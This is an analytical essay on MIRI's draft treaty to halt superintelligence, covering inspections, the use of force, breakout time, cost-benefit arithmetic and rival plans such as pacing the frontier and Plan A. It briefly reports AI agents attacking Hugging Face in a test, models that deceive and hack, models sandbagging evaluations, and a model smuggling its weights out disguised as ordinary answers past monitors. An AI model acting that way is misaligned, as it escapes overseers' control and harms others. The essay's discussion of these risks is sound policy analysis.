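Suppose an American satellite photo shows that a warehouse in a member country has far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs, and an electrician tells the CTB that the building is full of AI chips. The CTB's Information Consolidation division would collect both reports and share them with the United States and China, which would each investigate with their own intelligence agencies.

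The United States could then ask the country for an explanation and send its complaint to the Director-General and the Council. The country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. MIRI modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. Scher and colleagues think that even five days may be too long.

If the answer was unconvincing, the United States could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Council approved, the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search anyone who left. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors, so the CTB would keep lists of people members had already approved. If the Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator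 give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

These deadlines are short for diplomacy but not for AI training. In the five days allowed for an answer, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the Strict Threshold four times over, though a run on the scale of today's frontier models would still take it months. A government that was cheating could also use the five days to move its chips, because nobody could search departing trucks until the Council called an inspection. An accuser would therefore do better to go straight to the Council, as Article X allows, but the Council has no deadline for its decision. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. That is not many for a country as large as China, because a site with a thousand chips can look like any other commercial building.

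The electrician would be taking a risk too. Under Article X, the CTB must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also not "filter or withhold" information from the United States and China. Someone who exposed a secret Chinese project might reasonably fear that the Chinese government would learn their name. People could report anonymously, and negotiators could remove the conflict by adding an exception for whistleblowers' names.

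### When a member could use force

As a last step, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to try, could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

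Any force would have to be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping the project. The attacker could not annex land or overthrow the government, and would have to limit harm to civilians where practical. It would publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for ending the attack. It would have to stop when the coalition certified that the project had ended, when the chips had been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker itself decided the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

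The attacker would not need permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards and could penalise a member that had used force improperly, but under the consensus rule it could not penalise the United States or China without that country's consent.

The test for using force is also broader than it first appears, because Article II requires members to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This would include a small company that secretly spent about a million dollars on a run just above the Strict Threshold, even if its model was well behind today's best. The rule on proportionality should prevent members from bombing the company, but each member would judge for itself what was proportionate.

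Scher and colleagues cite three attacks as precedents: the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010; the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The precedent they give for North Korea, which had tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, is sanctions.

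The Iranian case also shows why a government might not want to declare its data centres or gather its chips in a few known places. Iran had agreed to run its centrifuges at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and both were hit in 2025. MIRI's notes to the book's version present consolidation as an advantage because it makes a violator's equipment easier to strike.

### Countries outside the agreement

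Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to countries that had not joined. MIRI argues that the treaty could work even if some countries stayed out, because their existing chips would wear out and they would find it virtually impossible to make modern replacements if the United States, China and their close allies had all joined. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

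This is a reasonable plan for countries with few chips, but MIRI considers it vital that countries with very many chips join. A country that stayed out could attract researchers, keep improving algorithms, or host secret work for a member. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, and that most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Denying a country the equipment is more likely to work with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because so few companies can make advanced chips, but it does little to stop a country that already has plenty of them. *Wouldn't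 some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some nations might recklessly go ahead even if most understood the danger, and concludes that a ban would need strict enforcement.

### Leaving the agreement

A member could leave if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to destroy all its covered clusters and chip-making machines or move them abroad to a place the Council approved. After it left, other countries could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond those they could readily find in past treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

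To leave the treaty legally, the United States would have to give up almost every large AI data centre in the country and get China's agreement on where the chips went. These exit rules would mainly restrain governments that intended to obey them, since a president who wanted to build superintelligence would be more likely to expel the inspectors without notice.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could also make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries. These measures would be harder to evade than a promise, but each power would have to trust its rival not to use a switch in an unrelated quarrel, such as one over Taiwan.

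Even a treaty with no end date can collapse. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to military alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Nazi Germany. The longest of its seven examples, the alliance of China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan, lasted ten years. MIRI acknowledges that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A halt on AI might have to last for decades, and if it worked, the threat could seem less urgent.

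### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to build superintelligence once it started trying. If the world had got rid of its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They accept that breakout could be much quicker if the chips still existed, but don't say how quick.

A country with a million H100-equivalents, running at the rates that Scher and colleagues assume, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over a day. A run of 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the largest known one, would take about four months. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence. The country would need to bring researchers back together, and it might need better algorithms that the research ban had kept anyone from developing. But its existing models could help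 with the work. Breakout might then take months or a few years instead of a decade.

Scher and colleagues would let the chips exist so that people could keep using today's AI, and because access to it would give countries a reason to join. They also believe inspectors could monitor the chips well enough that a longer breakout time would not clearly justify shutting them all off. The draft includes less drastic measures meant to lengthen breakout time, such as letting the Council cap chip production and keeping chips where other countries could disable them.

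This choice would make a crisis more dangerous. Sanctions often take years to work, if they work at all. If a country might succeed within months, its rivals would have to decide early whether to use force. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough to stop rogue states. That is plausible for a small country whose data centres other countries have mapped, but much less so for the United States or China.

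### The risk of war

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, highlights the book's call for a coalition to destroy rogue data centres, with airstrikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear-armed country refused to join and ignored every warning, the coalition could back down, and then nobody would believe its next threat, or it could attack and perhaps start a war that killed far more people than the data centre would have. The threat alone might lead the country to hide its computers and work faster.

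MIRI replies that governments that understood the danger might attack with or without an agreement, and that the draft would give them other ways to settle the matter first. Scher and colleagues add that it is safer to state openly what would provoke an attack and what limits would apply. This answers part of the objection. A government that knows the rules is less likely to provoke an attack by mistake, quick inspections could clear up false alarms, and a public list of targets might reassure a country that its missile bases were not among them.

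But the reply assumes that governments already fear superintelligence enough to go to war over it. A less worried government might attack only because the agreement had made an attack seem legitimate. A nuclear-armed country whose data centres had been attacked would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate, and a country outside the agreement would never have made that promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other answer is that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons. The strength of this argument depends on how likely that catastrophe is. Suppose a rogue project has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence if nobody stops it. If a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the project has a 1% chance of doing so. At MIRI's figure of 90%, it has a 9% chance. Many people would think it reckless to accept a 5% risk of nuclear war to prevent a 1% risk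 of extinction, but might accept it to prevent a 9% risk, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, but it may not be enough to justify every attack that Article XII would permit.

MIRI's writings also differ on what the threat of force is for. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as central to the agreement, meaning that a country would not start a project it expected others to destroy. *The Coalition* argues that some powerful actors "cannot be deterred" because they are too attracted by the prize, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to succeed. Each view could be true of some countries. But if the leader of a nuclear power could not be deterred, clear rules would not prevent war, and MIRI's only remaining argument would be that superintelligence is worse than war.

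### What either power could block

If the suspicious warehouse were in Nevada, the American government could refuse to approve the inspection and then block any finding that it had broken the agreement. It could do the same for an ally, and so could China. An appeal to the UN Security Council wouldn't help, since both countries have a veto there too. By contrast, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

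Scher and colleagues deal with this by relying less on the Council. American and Chinese officials would both have to approve every monitored training run in person, and each government would have its own intelligence service and all the CTB's information. A government convinced that the other was cheating could act alone. This partly solves the problem, because a veto could not keep the other side ignorant, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. However, a government might also refuse an inspection to protect real military secrets. Its rival would then have to choose, without the inspection's findings, between doing nothing, imposing its own sanctions and using force.

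Negotiators could fix much of this by letting each power make a few inspections a year that the other could not refuse. Both governments would probably be hard to persuade. Chatham House considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both countries at present, partly because China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights.

### Surveillance and authoritarian rule

An agency that tracks chips and researchers could help a dictator. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Under MIRI's draft, governments would know where almost every large cluster was and keep track of where some researchers worked, and the Council might be able to switch chips off remotely. A government could use these powers to cut off an opposition party's computers or to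 treat a critic's work as banned research.

Scher and colleagues accept that people could misuse parts of the agreement, but argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. They say a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the AI was aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison does not make the agreement any less open to abuse. It also fits poorly with MIRI's view that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape everyone's control, since the people most likely to worry about ten individuals controlling one are those who think MIRI is wrong about alignment.

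The more direct reply is that safeguards could prevent abuse. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The draft would protect whistleblowers and let a researcher's own government send an observer to watch for misconduct when foreign officials interview the researcher.

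But these protections have large gaps. Only governments can use the draft's dispute procedure, so a wrongly accused researcher would have to rely on domestic courts, which may not be independent. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. An independent court of appeal and published reasons for each ban would answer the objection better than a comparison with a worse future. When MIRI published the draft in November 2025, it planned to discuss the authoritarian threat in a later post, but its team blog lists no such post up to September 2026.

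### Rules made by two countries

Most countries would have to follow the agreement without much say in it. The Council could amend the text without their consent, and a country that objected could leave only by giving up its large clusters and any chip factories. The Netherlands would have much more to lose than most of these countries, because the chip-equipment maker ASML is based there.

Scher and colleagues reply that the draft reflects the real balance of power, that the Council could expand, and that it could invite other countries to take part in some of its discussions. Other members would also not have to pay towards the regular budget. These points explain why the United States and China might prefer this arrangement, but they don't make it fair to other countries.

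The version of the treaty in MIRI's book outlines a fairer system, in which every member has a vote. The November draft could borrow from it and still keep the two vetoes. For example, amendments could require approval from both the Council and a majority of all members, while the Director-General kept the power to tighten limits for 30 days in an emergency. Permanent changes would take longer, but other countries would have a reason to see the rules as partly their own.

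## What a long halt would cost and whether the risk justifies it

Even a fair and well-enforced halt might have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would be justified even if MIRI is far too pessimistic, because no government should accept even a 10% chance of extinction.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

Scher and colleagues point out that people routinely take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than an AI catastrophe and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. A danger 500 times less likely that would kill a millionth as many people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing about 8,200, or fewer than two expected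 deaths.

A 10% risk would call for very strong precautions, but the comparison doesn't show that governments should choose a ban. Nuclear regulators usually make operators reduce the danger and then let them run the plant. MIRI answers that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so regulators would have no safety standard to enforce. Superintelligence might also provide some benefits that are available no other way, whereas a country without nuclear power can get electricity from other sources. People accept risks of 10% or more if refusing seems worse, as when a very sick patient agrees to a dangerous operation.

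### What people would lose and what they would keep

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, would hurt industry and financial markets, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would end the American lead in AI. They estimate that this lead is only about six months, but the United States would be giving it up to its main rival.

The financial losses could be very large. Epoch AI counted about 20 million frontier AI chips, and if each cost as much as an H100 did in 2025, their owners paid more than $600 billion for them. The chips would keep some of their value, because companies could still use them to run existing models. But investors paid for them in the hope of much better models, and a few companies and their lenders and shareholders would bear much of the loss. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could seize chips if it paid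 compensation. Most large data centres would stay with their owners, however, and the government might not have to compensate them for profits lost to the ban.

MIRI does not dispute that superintelligence could be enormously useful. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's Malo Bourgon says that a superintelligence people could steer might bring "a scale of abundance and flourishing" that would otherwise be impossible, but doubts whether anyone can steer it.

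People would keep the AI they already have, and scientists could keep developing AI for narrow purposes such as medicine. Factories could make chips to replace worn-out ones, and somewhat more for approved uses. A hospital could keep its chatbot and buy a better program for reading scans, but it could not get a much more capable general assistant. The hospital would keep less of its current AI if governments also restricted the strongest existing models, which they may now need to do.

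### The people who would die while they waited

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes the most detailed argument for hurrying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

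Bostrom's simplest model counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live, which average about 40. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average would rise to about 1,400 years. The model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If building it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33%, still more than three times the risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

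Few people would choose a 95% chance of dying at once for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years, although this would give them 70 years on average instead of 40. Bostrom accounts for some of this caution in later models. He also considers how research could make AI safer during a delay, which changes the results much more. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 95%, slightly above MIRI's estimate, the best delay is over 15 years. If research cuts that 95% risk by only a hundredth each year, and people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 93 years. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger could therefore use Bostrom's model to defend a halt of several decades.

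For a risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the same model is zero. Waiting a year would cut the risk by about one percentage point, but in the model one person in 40 would die during that year. That rate would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The model overstates near-term deaths because it gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, whereas many people now alive are young and will probably live for decades. With the actual death rate, the best delay would be about five years.

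Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing, probably for months or a few years, before using it widely. He argues that researchers would learn fastest when they could study the finished system. MIRI wants to stop earlier because such a system might be dangerous as soon as anyone ran it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so keeping a model from the public does not necessarily contain it.

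A halt would harm some people more than others. A healthy 30-year-old could survive a 15-year wait for better medicine, but most 85-year-olds would die first. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from developing AI quickly, and that a government that gives priority to the worst off should favor a shorter delay. He also warns that a temporary ban could become permanent. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, and either the United States or China could block an amendment to relax it. Bostrom adds that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

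The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That is a reasonable demand, but people dying of diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a halt either. The better argument for caution is that extinction is permanent, while governments can end a halt that turns out to be a mistake, though too late for anyone who died during it.

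### A break-even example

A simpler calculation illustrates how long a halt could last before it led to more deaths than it prevented. It is not a forecast, and it counts only people now alive and treats all deaths as equally bad.

A 10% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent nearly all of those deaths, say 55 million. Each year of delay would then mean 55 million preventable deaths. If the halt removed the whole risk, the deaths from delay would equal the expected deaths avoided after about 15 years (820 ÷ 55).

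| Assumptions | Expected deaths the halt prevents | Deaths for each year of delay | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, and the halt removes all of it | 820 million | 55 million | 15 years |
| 1% risk | 82 million | 55 million | 1.5 years |
| 50% risk | 4.1 billion | 55 million | 75 years |
| 10% risk, but the halt removes only half of it | 410 million | 55 million | 7.5 years |
| 10% risk, but superintelligence would prevent half as many deaths | 820 million | 27.5 million | 30 years |

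The figure of 75 years is too high, because annual deaths would rise as the people now alive grew older. Roughly half of today's population would be dead in about 40 years, so a halt of about that length would break even if it removed a 50% risk.

The example also assumes that someone saved from a heart attack gains as much as someone saved from extinction. This is reasonable if superintelligence reverses ageing, since both could then live for centuries. But if it only cured diseases, and each person it saved lived another 15 years while each victim of extinction lost 40, the break-even point for a 10% risk would move from 15 years to about 40 years.

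MIRI says a halt might have to last for decades, and a 10% risk may not be enough to justify that. On the assumptions in the first row, a 30-year halt would cause twice as many deaths as it prevented. The two numbers would be equal if the risk were about 20%. MIRI's estimate of 90% is well above that, but someone who accepts only the 10% figure needs another reason to support so long a halt, such as expecting smaller benefits from superintelligence or being concerned for future generations.

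A short halt is easier to justify. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In the example, five years would be worthwhile if they cut a 10% risk by about a third. The size of the reduction depends on how well researchers used the time, and the draft treaty would stop them from building more capable models to study. If they made no progress, the halt would cause deaths without preventing any, unless governments kept it in place until the risk fell.

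Medical progress during a halt would reduce the harm done by waiting. Bostrom suggests that good anti-ageing treatments, whether from ordinary medicine or specialised AI, could make a much longer wait worthwhile. The draft treaty's exceptions for medical AI are therefore especially important, because each year of the halt would be more harmful if inspectors were slow to approve such work.

### If future generations count

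Extinction would also prevent all later births. Suppose 130 million people would be born each year for the next thousand years, or 130 billion in all. A 10% risk of extinction would then mean 13 billion fewer births on average, in addition to the 820 million expected deaths among people now alive. If each future life counted as much as a present one, the break-even point would move from 15 years to about 250.

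Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from a point of view that counts future generations, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out, and much of the criticism in the comments on its LessWrong copy was about that omission. One critic argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on amenities for the present population.

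Both could be right, because people can care about future generations without counting each future person as much as a living one. Even if each future life counted for only a twentieth of a present one, the break-even point in the example would be about 27 years, close to the length of halt MIRI has in mind.

Waiting also endangers future generations, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk from AI with this background risk, and finds that a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it. Waiting then makes sense as long as each year of research cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If that risk started at 10% and fell by a tenth each year, waiting would stop making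 sense after about 22 years. Concern for future generations can therefore justify a halt lasting decades, but not one that continues after safety research has stopped reducing the risk by much.

### Whether governments can use these probabilities

All these results depend on the probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of it are too weak to justify costly policies. Forecasters have no past cases or agreed theory to go on, and a good record on other questions is little evidence that they can judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better. Someone who says 1% when the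 true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecasting tournament held in late 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. In the break-even example, a 3% risk would justify a halt of up to four and a half years, and a 0.38% risk would justify a halt of up to about seven months. They add that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

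This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement. It does not show that the risk is small, and a government that lets companies continue is also judging the risk. The claimed benefit of 55 million lives a year is at least as speculative as the 10%, because nobody has a record of predicting what a superintelligence would cure. A government that distrusted both numbers could not use this kind of calculation to justify either a long halt or a rush to build superintelligence.

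Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side instead of asking for a single probability. Two people could both put the chance of extinction at 25% for different reasons. One might think the evidence gives 25% support to extinction and 75% to survival, while the other might think it gives 0.1% to extinction and 0.3% to survival, and that the rest is ignorance.

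The second person has more reason to favour a short halt that governments could extend, because a few years of research might change the estimate a lot. MIRI would reply that the best reason to stop is that nobody knows where the danger begins. But that reason does not weaken with time unless researchers learn something, while on the example's assumptions each year of waiting would lead to another 55 million deaths. Governments could use the draft's three-yearly review conferences to decide whether safety research was reducing the risk fast enough to justify continuing the halt.

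## Alternatives to a halt

Someone who fears superintelligence may still think a long halt would cost too much or would not last. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher compared a halt with three alternatives and rated how much risk from each of four dangers would remain. In their ratings, "bad lock-in" means that a tyranny or other harmful arrangement becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
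|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In a US national project, the American government would race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development everywhere. Light-touch regulation would leave most decisions to the companies, and MIRI described the world of April 2026 this way. In the sabotage scenario, countries would keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's most advanced projects. Barnett and Scher reject the national project and light-touch regulation mainly because both lead to superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They reject the sabotage arrangement because it could start a war and might not stay stable.

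These ratings are judgements, and they overrate the halt because they assume governments have already put it in place. The difficulty of doing so is listed separately as a drawback. The comparison also has no row for slowing down without stopping, which became the main rival to MIRI's proposal in 2026.

### Pacing the frontier

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic came out in favour of an option to pause frontier AI development. According to Quartz (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wanted AI developers and governments to be able to slow or temporarily pause that development together. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would back a pause only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to those that continued.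 Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company gave few specifics about how a joint pause would work.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. They would keep training new models but take enough time to align them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

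His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

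In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and governments or licensed testers would examine the model. A government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

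The best argument for pacing is that it would give researchers time to study dangerous AI. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because learning about dangerous AI from that year's models was like learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. However, researchers could study the same models during a halt. The argument favours pacing over a halt only if they would soon exhaust what today's models can teach them and need better ones.

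MIRI's objection to regulation, that nobody knows what would make superintelligence safe, applies to pacing too. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that the company had followed its safety procedures, but not that the procedures would work on a superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

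The proposed measures may also delay AI progress by much less than Amodei wants. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates their effects using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every small improvement to an AI model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would cause a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

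The forecasting model has been wrong before, and Amodei would let a government agency make the wait much longer. But even the highest of these estimates is less than half the shorter period Amodei hopes for. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in democratic countries alone would not be enough.

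Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting the AI industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The fact that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's essay does little to reassure him. His objection is stronger against voluntary promises than against a law that lets a government block a model over a company's protests.

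Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Pacing could still be useful to MIRI, whose staged route to a treaty also begins with weaker measures. For example, inspectors who had spent a year inside an AI company would know where to look if governments later decided to stop AI development.

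### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, a detailed scenario of how it would like the next fourteen years to go. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They also make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

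The early stages resemble MIRI's draft. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. But in the early 2030s they start training more capable AI again. They cap its abilities, raise the cap in both countries at the same time, and let companies sell the resulting AI. In the mid-2030s they hold the cap at about the level of the best human experts. They then use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and most other problems, and allow superintelligence only when they are confident it will be safe.

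Such a plan would give people many of AI's benefits during the delay, so waiting would do much less harm. It would also give safety researchers far more help than they could get under MIRI's research ban. Each government would have a reason to keep the agreement going while its country's economy boomed.

MIRI wants to stop AI development before anyone builds an AI that can do AI research by itself. Plan A deliberately goes past that point. Some readers doubt that millions of AIs as able as the best human experts could work for years without producing something smarter. Regulators would have to let these AIs improve alignment methods but not AI in general, and inspectors would find the two hard to tell apart. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research practices, and that competing companies would work out alignment step by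 step. That avoids forcing one method on everyone, but it leaves a lot to the companies' judgement.

The plan's main safeguard is control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to, though nobody expects this to contain a true superintelligence. The AIs would stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did, and testers would keep trying to break the defences.

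These precautions are far stricter than OpenAI's were in July 2026, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that control must fail. But slow connections would be hard to combine with a booming AI business. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's worked example, 72 chips answering questions send out about 1.4 megabytes a second. In about eleven days, their ordinary answers would add up to as much data as DeepSeek-R1's weights. A connection that fast would no longer stop a model from sending out its weights, though the model would have to disguise them as answers, which monitors might notice.

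Making research public would let outsiders catch careless work and keep any company from getting far ahead, but anyone with hidden chips would also learn the best methods. MIRI would therefore ban publishing such research.

### Using a short lead to solve alignment

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes Astral Codex Ten, also defends a plan in case governments fail to agree on a pause. He imagines that the companies most concerned about alignment are a few months ahead of everyone else. They would stop making their AI more capable for as long as their lead lasted, perhaps two to six months, and spend the time on alignment. They would wait until the last possible moment to stop, because AI just short of superintelligence would be the most useful research assistant and the most similar to the system they needed to align. Just before a less careful competitor caught up, they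 would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned.

The alternatives from Amodei (a year or two), Plan A (years of work by expert-level AIs) and Alexander (a few months) all rely on AI to help solve alignment, so they face Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that people could not trust such an AI or tell which of its answers were right. Plan A's supporters reply that AIs may become less trustworthy only gradually as they improve. They say researchers could start by giving AIs simple work that people can check, use the results to make the AIs more reliable, and then give them harder problems.

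That procedure is reasonable for researchers who have years to follow it, but much less convincing for a company with a few months. Checking a subtle result takes time however quickly the AI produced it, and if the company discovered in the last week that an early result was wrong, it could be too late to fix the error. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and prefers a global pause lasting decades. He disagrees with people who want careful companies to stop alone and raise awareness, but have no plan for what happens if competitors continue. If he is right that the race would continue without them, a company that stopped early would lose its chance to use its lead for safety. Critics of the AI companies could answer that keeping the lead helps drive the race.

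### Racing to keep a democratic lead

A national project has some advantages. One government-run programme could enforce the same safeguards everywhere and guard its secrets better than several companies could. If superintelligence gives its owner great power, many people would rather a democracy owned it. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build such AI first, though he wants democracies to use part of their lead to develop it more slowly.

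MIRI replies that a country cannot gain power from an AI it doesn't control, so even if the United States won the race, the AI would sooner or later hold the power. A race might also provoke other countries to attack before anyone won. And the US government would need to know how far ahead it was, which is hard to measure because AI improves faster than the tests and a model may deliberately do badly on them.

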